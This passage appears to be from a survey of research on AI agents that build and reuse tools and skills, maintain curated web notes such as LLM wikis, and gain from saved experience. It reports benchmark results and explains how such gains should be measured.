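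An agent can also build tools before anyone gives it work. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores a website, proposes small tasks for itself and practises them. When a language model judges an attempt successful, the system turns it into a Python function, then runs the function with sample inputs and corrects errors. With GPT-4o, 160 rounds of practice or testing per site raised the success rate on WebArena from 22.6 to 29.8 per cent. On four live websites, where the researchers checked 57 tasks by hand, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 56.2 per cent, although the rate on the car site didn't change.

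The agent practised for 800 rounds across the five WebArena sites, almost as many rounds as the benchmark has tasks. It would need to work on those sites for much longer to justify that effort. The practice could be more worthwhile if several agents shared the resulting library of functions. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, raised its success rate from 9.2 to 14.1 per cent by using functions that GPT-4o had built.

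Zheng and colleagues also compared the agent's functions with ones that people had made from the websites' official programming interfaces. The two sets did about equally well on the forum and the shop, where the official interfaces cover less of the site. The human-made functions did better on the map service and on GitLab, a site for managing code.

To prepare for a test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the agent in *Memento-Skills* trained on 788 questions with known answers, and its library grew from 5 skills to 235. It then answered 38.7 per cent of 342 new questions correctly. A version that retrieved skills and collected feedback, but never rewrote or added skills after a failure, scored 17.9 per cent. *Memento-Skills* attributes the gain to the exam's subject categories, since a skill improved on one biology question often suited another.

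Its result on GAIA, a set of varied questions that require web browsing and other tools, is less convincing. The full system answered 66.0 per cent of 65 new questions correctly and the limited version 52.3 per cent, a difference of about nine questions. If the two scores came from independent samples, the margin of error would be roughly 17 points, so chance could explain the gap. The agent also never used most of the skills it had improved in training, because no test question was similar enough for them to apply. Its training score rose much further, from 65.1 to 91.6 per cent, but in training it retried the same questions after feedback.

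### Tools made for a single task

A tool can be worth writing even if the agent uses it for only one task. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that starts every software problem with only a command line. Its instructions allow it to write tools for any purpose, including tools that are useful only for the current problem. After each step, it receives a short message prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help.

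In one case, the agent wrote its own program for editing files, which printed a warning when the text it should replace wasn't in the file. The standard command `sed` reports success even then, so an agent can wrongly conclude that it has made a change. For another problem, the agent wrote a tool that displayed library catalogue records in a readable form, which helped it understand the test cases.

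Xia and colleagues built this system on mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent of about 100 lines of code. They compared the two on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per problem in brackets:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | With tools made during the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% ($0.04) | 63.0% ($0.05) |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% ($0.28) | 68.4% ($0.27) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% ($0.56) | 75.4% ($0.68) |
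| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% ($0.46) | 77.4% ($0.48) |

With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 24 more problems, at an extra cost of about $2.50 each. All four models improved, so the gain is probably not due to chance. But the repeated reminders also made the agent reflect on its progress, which could have helped even without new tools.

Nothing carries over from one problem to the next, so this isn't evidence of learning between tasks. But it does suggest comparing tool libraries with a stricter baseline, an agent that writes new tools as it needs them. If an agent can do that reliably, a library helps only if finding and checking an old tool takes less work or is more reliable than writing a new one. The studies of reused tools mostly compared agents with and without a library, and the agents without a library weren't instructed to build tools during the task.

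Xia and colleagues compared their agent, which starts afresh each time, with systems that keep their improvements. One of these systems, the Darwin-Gödel Machine, rewrites its own software and tests each change on a benchmark. One run costs around $22,000. On 60 of the SWE-bench problems, it solved 53.3 per cent, and the agent that starts afresh solved 65.0 per cent. The difference is only seven problems, and Xia and colleagues took the older systems' scores from earlier papers, so the comparison is weak evidence against keeping tools.

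### Skills from people and skills from models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of skill with having none in *SkillsBench*, a benchmark of 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and office work. They estimated that 81 of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. People supplied the skills from public repositories or their own professional experience, and test code checked whether each attempt passed. In the main experiment, 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with these skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

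The human-supplied skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Li and colleagues also express the gain as the share of possible improvement that the skills achieved:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skills}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}},$$

where the two values of *p* are the pass rates with and without skills. It averaged 25.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

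The skills helped most with specialised procedures that a model might not know. In one task, the agent had to find river stations at risk of flooding. The skill for this task specified the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for such estimates, and with it the pass rate rose from 1.9 to 68.5 per cent. Gains ranged from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked.

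Ordinary skills would probably produce a smaller gain than the 16.6-point average, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. On their 12-point quality scale, the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 and publicly available skills averaged 6.2.

Li and colleagues tested skills written by models with three of the combinations. They told an agent to read the task and its files and write skills for the task without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

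| Agent and model | No skills | Skills from the model | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with the model-written skills than with no skills. Some of these runs are missing, but counting every missing run as a pass would raise the scores by only one to three points.

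### Why did the models' own skills do worse?

The obvious explanation is that models write bad skills, and Li and colleagues found examples. In a task about a 3D scan, the model wrote a skill that confidently treated the measurements as millimetres and converted them. The solving agent ran the accompanying script without questioning it and got the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-supplied skill included a warning against this assumption. The example is less clear-cut than it looks, though, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.

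In many cases the skills' content made no difference because the agent never opened them. Li and colleagues examined runs with especially large gaps between conditions, and in 10 of the 12 they checked from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned the skills. Ignoring the skills can explain why an agent failed to improve, but it shouldn't make the agent do worse than it would with no skills. The 11-point drops for these two agents must therefore have another cause, such as bad advice in runs that did use the skills or some difference in how the runs were done.

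With Claude Code, writing the skills could also interfere with solving the task because both sessions shared a workspace and a single trial. In one trial, the agent used up the run writing skills. It had produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade it to solve the task. Such interference can't explain the results for Codex and Gemini CLI, which wrote their skills in advance.

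The most important difference between these results and the earlier ones may be when the skills were written. The models in SkillsBench wrote their skills before solving the task, so they had no successful run to draw on and no test results to correct them. ASI and SkillWeaver build their tools from runs that a model has judged successful, and *Memento-Skills* revises its skills after comparing answers with the correct ones. SkillsBench therefore shows that instructions a model writes in advance are a poor substitute for expert ones, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn from its own completed work.

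The estimate has also changed between versions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports results from an earlier version, which covered 86 tasks and seven combinations of agent and model. In that version, agents scored on average only 1.3 points lower with skills the models wrote than with no skills. Neither version showed a benefit from these skills, but the size of the harm is uncertain, and *SoK* calls for independent replication on other benchmarks.

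### How do the human-supplied skills fare in later tests?

In a later study, *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the human-supplied skills fit the benchmark's tasks too closely, so the gains from them may not fully carry over to ordinary use. For example, the three skills for a task about counting flood days together amount to step-by-step instructions. They explain how to download the water levels, give the exact address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days.

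Li and colleagues had tried to prevent this with automatic checks that rejected skills containing expected outputs, task-specific file names or commands copied from the solution. But when they examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found skills that named the right data source, gave the exact file format that the test inspected, or stated the property that the test checked. A skill can therefore fit a task very closely without copying the answer. A person who knows where the flood thresholds are published also supplies information that a model may lack, so SkillsBench's comparison of skills written by people and by models measures a difference in knowledge as well as in writing.

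Liu and colleagues ran 84 of the tasks under increasingly difficult conditions. They collected 34,198 public skills and required the agent, in some conditions, to find suitable ones itself. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% |
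| The task's own skills mixed with others | 43.5% |
| A search of the full collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the full collection, without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Most of the advantage disappeared once the agent had to find skills for itself. When nobody had written a skill for the task, the gain was three percentage points, or about eight of 252 runs. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower in that condition than with no skills.

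Liu and colleagues also let the agent explore each task and adapt the skills it had found. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark of command-line work, searching for skills and adapting them raised Opus 4.6's score from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent. A model can therefore write useful guidance if it works on the task first. But the agent used each adapted skill on the same task, so the test doesn't show whether it would have helped on later tasks.

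Other researchers have used SkillsBench to test methods for improving skills automatically, including SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills, but the benchmark has since changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses 87 tasks. Only 79 of them were among the 86 used to test SkillRevise, and some of those 79 had new instructions or files. A higher score in a later paper could therefore come from different tasks. To overturn Li and colleagues' result, a study would have to run all the conditions, including the one without skills, on the same version of the benchmark.

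### What limits reuse?

**Tests can miss errors.** SkillWeaver runs its functions on sample inputs, which catches crashes more reliably than silent errors such as swapped dates in the spreadsheet job. ASI and SkillWeaver both use a language model to judge whether a run succeeded, so they can save a tool from a run that failed. Stricter tests also reject more tools. ASI's programs passed its checks in 15.6 per cent of cases, while the system that saved instructions without testing them added some in 31.4 per cent.

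**A tool may be too specific to one task.** ASI's function for opening a shop's reviews contains the names of two menu links, "Marketing" and "All Reviews", and works only where those links exist. The function for searching reviews takes its search term as an argument, so it suits many more requests. In SkillsBench, the model-written skill with the best result named the faulty parts of one web page and listed the labels that the test would check. The agent passed every attempt with this skill and none with the human-supplied one, but the model's skill would be of little use on another page.

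Websites and programs also change. Wang and colleagues took ASI's functions from a simulated shop to the website of Target, an American retailer. The search function still worked, but the sorting function was written for a drop-down menu, and Target uses a sidebar. The agent usually noticed the mismatch and avoided the function. Even so, it completed 90 per cent of the ten shopping tasks, compared with 80 per cent without a library of functions, and took an average of 3.4 steps instead of 5.4. Letting it update its functions reduced the steps to 3.2 but did not change the success rate.

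A saved record of earlier problems makes such repairs easier. For example, one of SkillWeaver's functions identifies pills on a medical website. Its description records that the page had several buttons matching "Search" and that a later version picks out the right one. A separate problem is that an attacker can write a malicious skill that passes an ordinary test.

**Choosing skills becomes harder as the library grows.** Liu and colleagues measured what share of a task's own skills appeared in the top five results of a search of the collection of about 34,000 skills. A single search by embedding similarity found 47.0 per cent. An agent that could search repeatedly, using keywords, embeddings and the skills' full text, found 65.5 per cent. The agent found 26.6 per cent when it could search only by keyword.

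An agent may not load the right skills even when it has been given them. When Claude could choose freely, it loaded all of a task's own skills in 49 per cent of runs. Li and colleagues concluded that discovering the human-supplied skills was usually not the problem, but they counted a run if the agent opened any of the task's skills. Loading more skills doesn't always help. An instruction to load them all raised Claude's pass rate by 4.2 points but made almost no difference to Kimi's.

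To benefit from a stored tool, an agent must recognise that it fits the task and supply suitable arguments. For a hamburger recipe, GPT-4o failed to recognise that SkillWeaver's library had a suitable function. For a request for cookies without nuts on a recipe website, it chose the right search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" as the search term, and the website returned no results.

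### When does a tool pay for itself?

A tool has to save enough work to cover the cost of building it. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that an agent spends 40,000 tokens on writing and testing a tool. In half of all later tasks, the agent finds the tool and it works, which saves 6,000 tokens. Reading the tool's description and deciding whether to use it add 500 tokens to every task. The average net saving per task is

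$$0.5 \times 6{,}000 - 500 = 2{,}500 \text{ tokens},$$

so the tool breaks even after

$$\frac{40{,}000}{2{,}500} = 16 \text{ tasks}.$$

A tool recovers the cost of building it after *C* / (*pS* − *h*) tasks, where *C* is that cost, *p* is the share of tasks in which the tool works, *S* is the saving each time it works, and *h* is the overhead per task.

The break-even point of 16 tasks is an average, and luck matters with so few tasks. The agent needs at least eight successful uses to have broken even by then. If each task independently has a 50 per cent chance of providing one, the probability of reaching eight is about 60 per cent. After 24 tasks the agent needs at least nine, and the probability is about 92 per cent.

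The break-even point depends heavily on how often the tool works. If it works in a quarter of tasks, breaking even takes 40 tasks instead of 16. If it works in only one task in twelve, the savings just cover the overhead, and the agent never recovers the tokens it spent building the tool. Mistakes also delay breaking even. If the agent gets a wrong result from the tool in one task in ten and uses 5,000 tokens to correct it each time, the average saving falls to 2,000 tokens per task, and the tool breaks even after 20 tasks instead of 16.

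The overhead matters more when the library is large. Fifty tool descriptions of 500 tokens each would add 25,000 tokens to every task, and few of the tools would be useful in as many as half of all tasks. The harness can reduce the overhead by retrieving only a few descriptions, but the agent then loses the benefit of the right tool whenever the search misses it.

Token counts don't measure the value of getting more tasks right. Claude 4.5 Sonnet cost more per problem when it wrote its own tools, but it also solved more problems. For the accounts department, avoiding one wrong price might justify a script that never saves any tokens. On tokens alone, a cleaning script with these token counts would break even in the eighth month if it worked every month and the supplier didn't change its file format before then.

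## How do agents collect and maintain notes from the web?

An agent that needs a fact from the web can search for it every time, save the pages it finds, or write its own notes about them. Notes, like tools an agent builds for itself, are worth making only if they shorten or improve later work.

| Practice | Cost of saving | Cost of each later use | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search afresh | None | Searching, opening and reading pages again | Pages that have since changed or disappeared; earlier work of comparing them |
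| Save raw pages | Storage and perhaps an index | Finding and reading the relevant passages | Later changes to the page; earlier work of comparing pages |
| Write curated notes | Reading, selecting, linking and later upkeep | Reading a short note, and sometimes its source | Details and qualifications left out of the note; later changes to the page |

In the spreadsheet job, the agent would need a fresh search to learn that the supplier changed its unit of sale yesterday. But a saved copy of the page preserves what the supplier had published when the copy was made, even if the supplier later takes the page down.

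Many agents combine these practices. In *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory*, Jones (2026) describes an agent that helps her plan technology conferences. It keeps raw material about past events in one folder and writes pages on speakers, sessions and trends in another. In later runs, the agent starts from the written pages and opens the raw material only when it needs to.

### What survives a long search

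An agent may need notes even during its first task. Suppose a research agent opens 60 web pages of 8,000 tokens each. The total, 480,000 tokens, would not fit in a context window of 272,000. The agent can instead keep an evidence file. After reading each page, it saves the relevant passage, the page's address and a line on what the passage supports. At 200 tokens a page, the file comes to 12,000 tokens.

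When the harness clears the context window, the evidence file remains on disk, and the agent can reload it and continue. The agent loses the rest of each page unless it also saved a copy. If it didn't record which searches found nothing and why it rejected sources, it loses that information too and may repeat the same searches.

*ReSum* (2025) uses a running summary. A summary tool reads the question and the search history, then condenses the information that could help answer the question. *ReSum* does not ask the tool to list missing information, out of concern that such a list would distract it and trap the agent in repeated checking. The paper reports that the tool still identified gaps and suggested next steps when necessary. The disadvantage of any such summary is that a model has to decide what matters before the search is finished, so it may leave out a detail that later turns out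 to be important.

*WebWeaver* (2025) organises its evidence around an outline that changes during the research. On DeepResearchGym, which grades research reports on qualities such as depth and support, it averaged 96.77 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 91.27 for OpenAI's deep research system. With a small Qwen3 model, WebWeaver's average fell to 77.27, and its score for support fell from 98.73 to 63.77. These results compare complete systems with different models, so they don't show how much saving the evidence affects the scores.

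### The LLM wiki

An evidence file usually serves one question. In April 2026, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *LLM Wiki*, a text for people to paste into their own agents, which proposed a way to keep adding to the same notes for months. He objected that ordinary retrieval makes a model find and combine the same fragments every time someone asks a question that draws on several documents. In his pattern, the model combines the fragments when each source arrives and saves the result.

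The files form three layers. The raw sources are saved articles, papers and data, which the model reads but never changes. The wiki is a folder of linked text files that the model writes and the person mostly just reads. A third layer, which Karpathy calls the schema, is a file of instructions on how to organise and update the wiki. The work then has four steps:

1. The person chooses sources and saves them in the raw folder. For web articles, Karpathy recommends a browser extension that converts pages to plain text files.
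2. The model reads a new source and writes a summary page. It also revises the existing pages on the people, organisations and ideas involved, notes where the source contradicts them, and updates an index and a log. One source may lead to changes on 10 to 15 pages.
3. When the person asks a question, the model consults the index, opens the relevant pages and answers with citations. It can save a good answer as a new page.
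4. From time to time, the model checks the wiki for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links and pages that no other page links to. It also looks for gaps that a web search could fill.

When a supplier publishes a new pricing page, the model working for the accounts department might revise its page on that supplier and its comparison of all suppliers. If the model also saves its answers as new pages, it can repeat a mistake from one answer in later ones.

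Karpathy reports that an index is enough for a wiki of about 100 sources and several hundred pages, and that larger wikis need a search engine. The blog post *Agent memory as a file format* argues that following links is slow, since reaching a page *N* links deep takes *N* + 1 calls of perhaps two or three seconds each. It also argues that agents miss useful pages with unpromising titles, and it recommends embedding search over short notes instead. The post gives no measurements of either problem.

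Checking for contradictions also becomes harder as the wiki grows. A wiki of 500 pages has 124,750 pairs of pages, too many for a model to compare each time. In a comment under Karpathy's text, the user hmbseaotter describes checking only the pages that have changed and those linked to them. The user acknowledges that this misses contradictions between two old pages until the next full check.

In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version of the pattern at Tencent and classified the errors in the pages it produced. Links to pages that didn't exist made up 29.1 to 63.8 per cent of the detected errors, depending on the collection, and malformed references another 18.9 to 28.5 per cent. Ordinary code can find both, but the system uses a language model to find unsupported claims and contradictions by comparing pages with their sources and with each other. It also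 keeps an "Error Book", which turns each recurring mistake into a rule for writing later pages, such as never linking to a page that isn't in the index. When Ming and colleagues disabled the Error Book, F1 scores fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points on three sets of questions.

### What should a note contain?

In June 2026, two Google engineers published a file format based on the wiki pattern, intended to let one agent read notes that another wrote. *Introducing the Open Knowledge Format* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) defines a collection as a folder of text files, one for each concept. Each file begins with a block of labelled fields, of which only the type of concept is compulsory.

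That leaves a reader little basis for judging whether a note is true, especially if an agent wrote thousands overnight. *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) describes optional fields, added in July, for a note's sources, its writer, later verifications and the date after which someone should check it again. The format has no credibility score because a score would be subjective and soon out of date. The harness can use the fields to decide what to load, for example by giving an executive dashboard only figures that a person has verified.

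Abrahms (2026), in *A skill for single-player agentic knowledge management*, describes a personal system with similar fields. The invented note below uses his names for them. Suppose that the supplier's pricing page makes an exception for items marked S, none of which appeared in the first month's file:

```
---
id: supplier-a-price-unit
source: raw/supplier-a-pricing-2026-04-07.md
learned_at: 2026-04-07
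last_verified_at: 2026-05-06
valid_until: 2026-07-01
---
Supplier A's list prices are per box of ten, except for items
marked S, whose price is for a single item. This applies to
orders placed before 1 July 2026.
```

The claim includes its exception and time limit, so an agent that reads only the text still gets them. The source is a saved copy of the page, which the agent can compare with the note even if the supplier has since changed its website. A link to the live page would also be useful, because the agent can find a copying error by checking the saved copy, but not a new pricing policy. The note has separate dates for when the agent learned the claim, in April, and when it checked the claim against the live page, in May. The expiry date comes from the supplier. If a source doesn't give one, the agent or a person has to choose it based on how often such facts change.

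Real notes are often less complete. Abrahms's published example, about when a program creates a chat channel, has no expiry date and gives only a work session as its source. A later reader can tell when the agent recorded the claim but not which document to check. Abrahms reviews new facts himself before accepting them, and after a few months he had 277. His agents opened the details of at least one fact in 61 per cent of about 1,500 recent sessions, which suggests they find the notes relevant but doesn't show whether the notes improved their work.

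### How a claim loses its qualifications

A complete note can still lead to an error if the agent reads only a summary of it. Suppose that the model writes a page about Supplier A from the note, and then an overview of all suppliers from those pages:

| Text | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Original note | "Prices are per box of ten, except for items marked S. This applies to orders placed before 1 July 2026." |
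| First summary, on the supplier's page | "Prices are generally per box of ten." |
| Second summary, in the overview | "Supplier A: prices per box of ten." |

The first summary omits the date and the mark that identifies the exceptions, though "generally" still suggests that some exist. The second omits that hint too. Each reasonably shortens the text before it, but if the agent relies on the overview and the next file lists a stapler marked S at £12, it will divide by ten and record £1.20.

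A search for contradictions may miss the problem, because the overview doesn't plainly conflict with the supplier's page. To find it, the model would have to compare the overview with the original note or the saved web page. Writing the overview directly from the notes would also help, since the model would at least see the exception before deciding whether to keep it.

Readers of Karpathy's proposal raised the same concern. One, lidorshimoni, asked how to keep repeated rewriting from removing nuance or turning an invented detail into an accepted fact, and suggested tying claims to exact quotations from the raw files. Ming and colleagues mention overgeneralising from a source as one cause of errors in their wiki, but don't report how often the wiki omits a source's qualifications.

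### Do curated notes beat the original pages?

In controlled tests, agents have answered questions that draw on several documents better with curated notes than by retrieving from the original documents. The advantage depends on how the agent searches, and the tests don't show that notes are better when both methods use the same amount of computation.

The clearest comparison comes from Ming and colleagues, who kept the agent and the answering model the same but replaced the wiki with passages from the source documents. They used 500 questions from each of three sets and scored the answers by F1, given here as percentages:

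| What the system searched | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki pages, with repeated searching and reading | 83.9 | 73.9 | 91.1 |
| Source passages, with the same agent | 77.8 | 66.9 | 84.4 |
| Wiki pages, with a single search | 72.2 | 60.1 | 78.9 |
| Source passages, with a single embedding search | 76.4 | 61.1 | 81.5 |

The wiki gained 6.1 to 7.0 points when the agent could search repeatedly. With a single search, it scored slightly below ordinary retrieval from the sources on all three sets, though the two systems also used different search methods. The pages therefore seem to be useful mainly for helping the agent decide where to look next. The wiki also contained copies of the original articles, so the test supports adding notes to the sources but doesn't show that notes can replace them.

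The advantage disappeared on questions that needed only one document. In AuthTrace, a set of questions about the works of five Chinese prose writers, Ming and colleagues' wiki scored 76.0 per cent on these questions, while HippoRAG 2, the graph system that retrieves original passages, scored 78.3. On questions that needed four or more documents, the wiki scored 55.4 and HippoRAG 2 scored 46.5. Ming and colleagues suggest that the wiki sometimes omits fine details, which would fit this pattern.

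*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compares a browsing agent and its wiki with a system that retrieves passages once per question. Both used Claude Opus 4.7 to answer 13 questions about 24 research papers, and two other models graded the answers without being told which system had produced them. Cochran registered his predictions before either model had graded any answers, but 77 minutes after the wiki system began answering.

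On the four questions that most needed links between papers, the wiki scored 6.6 points higher than single-search retrieval on a ten-point scale for connecting findings. Cochran then tried splitting each question into smaller ones and searching for each separately. This closed about 94 per cent of the gap in synthesis scores and used fewer tokens than the wiki. Answer length may also have influenced the graders. Single-search answers averaged 385 words, split-question answers 604, and wiki answers 740.

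Karpathy describes the cost of maintaining a wiki as "near zero", which may be true of a person's time. In Cochran's test, compiling 24 papers used 905 million tokens, against 1.4 million for building the retrieval index. Most of the wiki's total was repeated input, which providers bill at a discount, but even after a correction for this the wiki cost about 100 times as much to build. It was also more expensive to use:

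$$\frac{1{,}651{,}357}{13} \approx 127{,}000 \text{ tokens per question}, \qquad \frac{78{,}093}{13} \approx 6{,}000.$$

The first figure is for the wiki and the second is for single-search retrieval. The wiki took more tokens both to build and to read, so using it could never have saved enough tokens to make up for those used to build it.

The effort needed to read a wiki depends on the harness, however. Cochran's agent could take up to 30 turns to browse the wiki for one question. Cochran reports that Zhang (2026), in a separate comparison, retrieved the relevant wiki pages directly and used a fraction of the context that ordinary retrieval needed. Huerta (2026) placed a whole compiled wiki in the context window. This approach scored 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for retrieval, but scored lower than retrieval on larger collections.

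Cochran also tested whether the passages that each system cited supported its claims. An automatic scorer found support for 53.8 per cent of the retrieval system's cited claims and 41.5 per cent of the wiki's. His first analysis had favoured the wiki, by 40.2 per cent to 18.9, but his script had cut off the ends of the longer passages that the retrieval system cited. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 claims and were less strict than the scorer. Both found support for 78 per cent of the retrieval system's claims. For the wiki's claims, one found support for 78 per cent and the other for 86. The analysis couldn't detect whether the wiki pages had left out qualifications from the papers, because it only compared the wiki's answers with the pages they cited.

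*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller test on course material. A wiki beat embedding-based retrieval on a set of 59 questions, and its lead was about three times larger when a question required several pages. The result comes from one run, and a language model graded the answers. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) warns that such graders tend to score fluent writing higher when the facts are newer than their training. This is a particular problem for web notes, which people often want for recent information. It's also a reason to give more weight to Ming and colleagues' F1 scores, which compare answers with a known reference.

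### Skills and knowledge pages together

An agent can write pages about its own experiments as well as about published sources. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *SimSkill* that did this while learning to use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. One part of the system proposes new tasks, another attempts them and a critic checks the results, as in Voyager, the Minecraft agent. The system saves reusable procedures as skills and facts as linked pages in the style of Karpathy's wiki. Each page has a summary, keywords, dates, sources, and links to related pages and skills.

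Skills store working procedures, while pages can store what the system learned from failed attempts. In one task, the agent tried three times to simulate a bicycle-sharing scheme. Each time it concluded that SUMO lacked a necessary feature, and the critic found a mistake in that conclusion. The system had no working procedure to save as a skill, but it wrote a page on what SUMO can and can't do for shared bicycles. Between attempts, it passed on the critic's feedback but not the detailed command log, which would have filled the context window.

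With Claude Opus 5, about 80 hours of this practice expanded the library from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and gave it to three other models. They wrote two sets of 40 new tasks, such as coordinating traffic lights along a road or estimating the effects of a bypass, and had Claude Opus 5 rerun the simulations to verify the results. The main baseline was Claude Code running the same model without SimSkill.

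On the first set, the full SimSkill system raised the number of solved tasks from 34 to 38 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 13 to 23 with Qwen3.7-Max. On the harder second set, it raised the number from 19 to 27 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 0 to 2 with Qwen3.7-Max. A third model, GLM-5.2, solved one fewer task with SimSkill on the first set and the same number on the second.

To separate the contributions, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system and repeated the first set with two of the models:

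| What the agent had | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 34 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| SimSkill's procedure with an empty library | 34 | 16 |
| Procedure and knowledge pages | 35 | 19 |
| Procedure and skills | 37 | 20 |
| Procedure, pages and skills | 38 | 23 |

The pages added one solved task for DeepSeek and three for Qwen, whether or not the skills were present. The skills added three for DeepSeek and four for Qwen. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of memory complement each other, but these differences are small for 40 tasks. If the runs were independent samples, chance alone could produce a gap of eight or nine tasks at Qwen's success rates. Only Qwen's overall gain of ten tasks clearly exceeds that margin. Using the same tasks in every condition probably reduces the margin, but the separate contributions of the pages and skills remain uncertain.

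The full system usually cost more to run. On the first set, the median cost per task rose from $0.49 to $0.78 with DeepSeek and from $1.03 to $1.84 with Qwen. With GLM it fell by about 31 per cent, even though the model solved one fewer task. These figures exclude the cost of the 80 hours of practice.

The result may also reflect knowledge that Claude Opus 5 had before it practised, because Opus 5 wrote most of the library and different models used it. To measure what the practice contributed, an experimenter could have Opus 5 write a second library about SUMO without running simulations, then give both libraries to the same models.

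## How much does saved experience improve an agent's later work?

In tests from 2025, agents that saved lessons or records from earlier tasks usually did better on later tasks of the same kind. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 80 percentage points and were largest when one saved procedure solved every task. There is much less evidence that experience with one kind of work helps with another. Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the gains may differ for current models.

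### What should the comparison be?

An agent that does better on its hundredth task than on its tenth may simply have met an easier task. To find out whether the store helped, an experimenter has to give the same later tasks to two agents with the same model, instructions and tools. One has the store it built from earlier tasks, and the other has an empty store. The gain on a task *x* is

$$G(x) = S(x, M, B) - S(x, \varnothing, B),$$

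where *S* is the average score, *M* is the store, ∅ is an empty store and *B* is the amount of computation each agent may use.

The agents being compared need equal token budgets because using a store usually takes extra computation. The agent reads more text, and it takes more model calls to judge its attempts and write the lessons. An agent with an empty store could use the same computation to check its answer or try again. The budget should also include the tokens used to build the store. If building it took a million tokens and it serves 100 tasks, the agent without it should get 10,000 extra tokens per task.

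The gain also depends on how closely the later task resembles the earlier ones:

| Later task | In the spreadsheet job | Where a gain could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The same task again | Cleaning April's price list a second time | The saved result |
| A similar task | Cleaning the same supplier's list for May | The note on dates, or the script |
| A task in a new domain | Checking employees' travel claims | A general habit, such as comparing row counts before and after a change |

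If a test contains repeated tasks, an agent can raise its score by looking up saved answers without getting better at new tasks. Suppose an agent can solve half of all tasks, and 30 of the 100 tasks in a test are exact repeats for which it has saved the right answer. It looks up those 30 and solves half of the other 70, so its score rises from 50 to 65. Looking up old answers is useful in ordinary work, but the 15-point gain would disappear as soon as the tasks stopped repeating.

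An experimenter can guard against this by scoring the repeats separately, or by changing the numbers in each question so that a saved answer is wrong but a saved method is still useful. The experimenter can also stop all changes to the store and then test it on tasks that weren't used to build it.

### How much comes from the store itself?

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) compared their system with a version that had an empty store. The system keeps a single text of strategies, worked solutions and pieces of code. After the model answers a question, it is called again as a curator to revise the text. It adds whatever seems likely to help again and corrects or removes entries that seem wrong.

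A second version also retrieves the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, and the curator updates the text before the model attempts the new question. In both versions, the curator has to judge for itself whether an answer was right.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the version with retrieval. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24.

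| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Empty store | Store from earlier questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Balancing equations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 97.8 |
| Balancing equations | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
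| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |

The instructions that came with the store also told the model how to structure its reasoning and how to write and run Python code. The agent with an empty store received these instructions too, but the agent with the plain prompt didn't. On the AIME questions, Claude's score rose by 33.9 points over the plain prompt, but the instructions alone accounted for 23.4 of those points. The store added 10.5 points for Claude and only 0.7 for GPT-4o.

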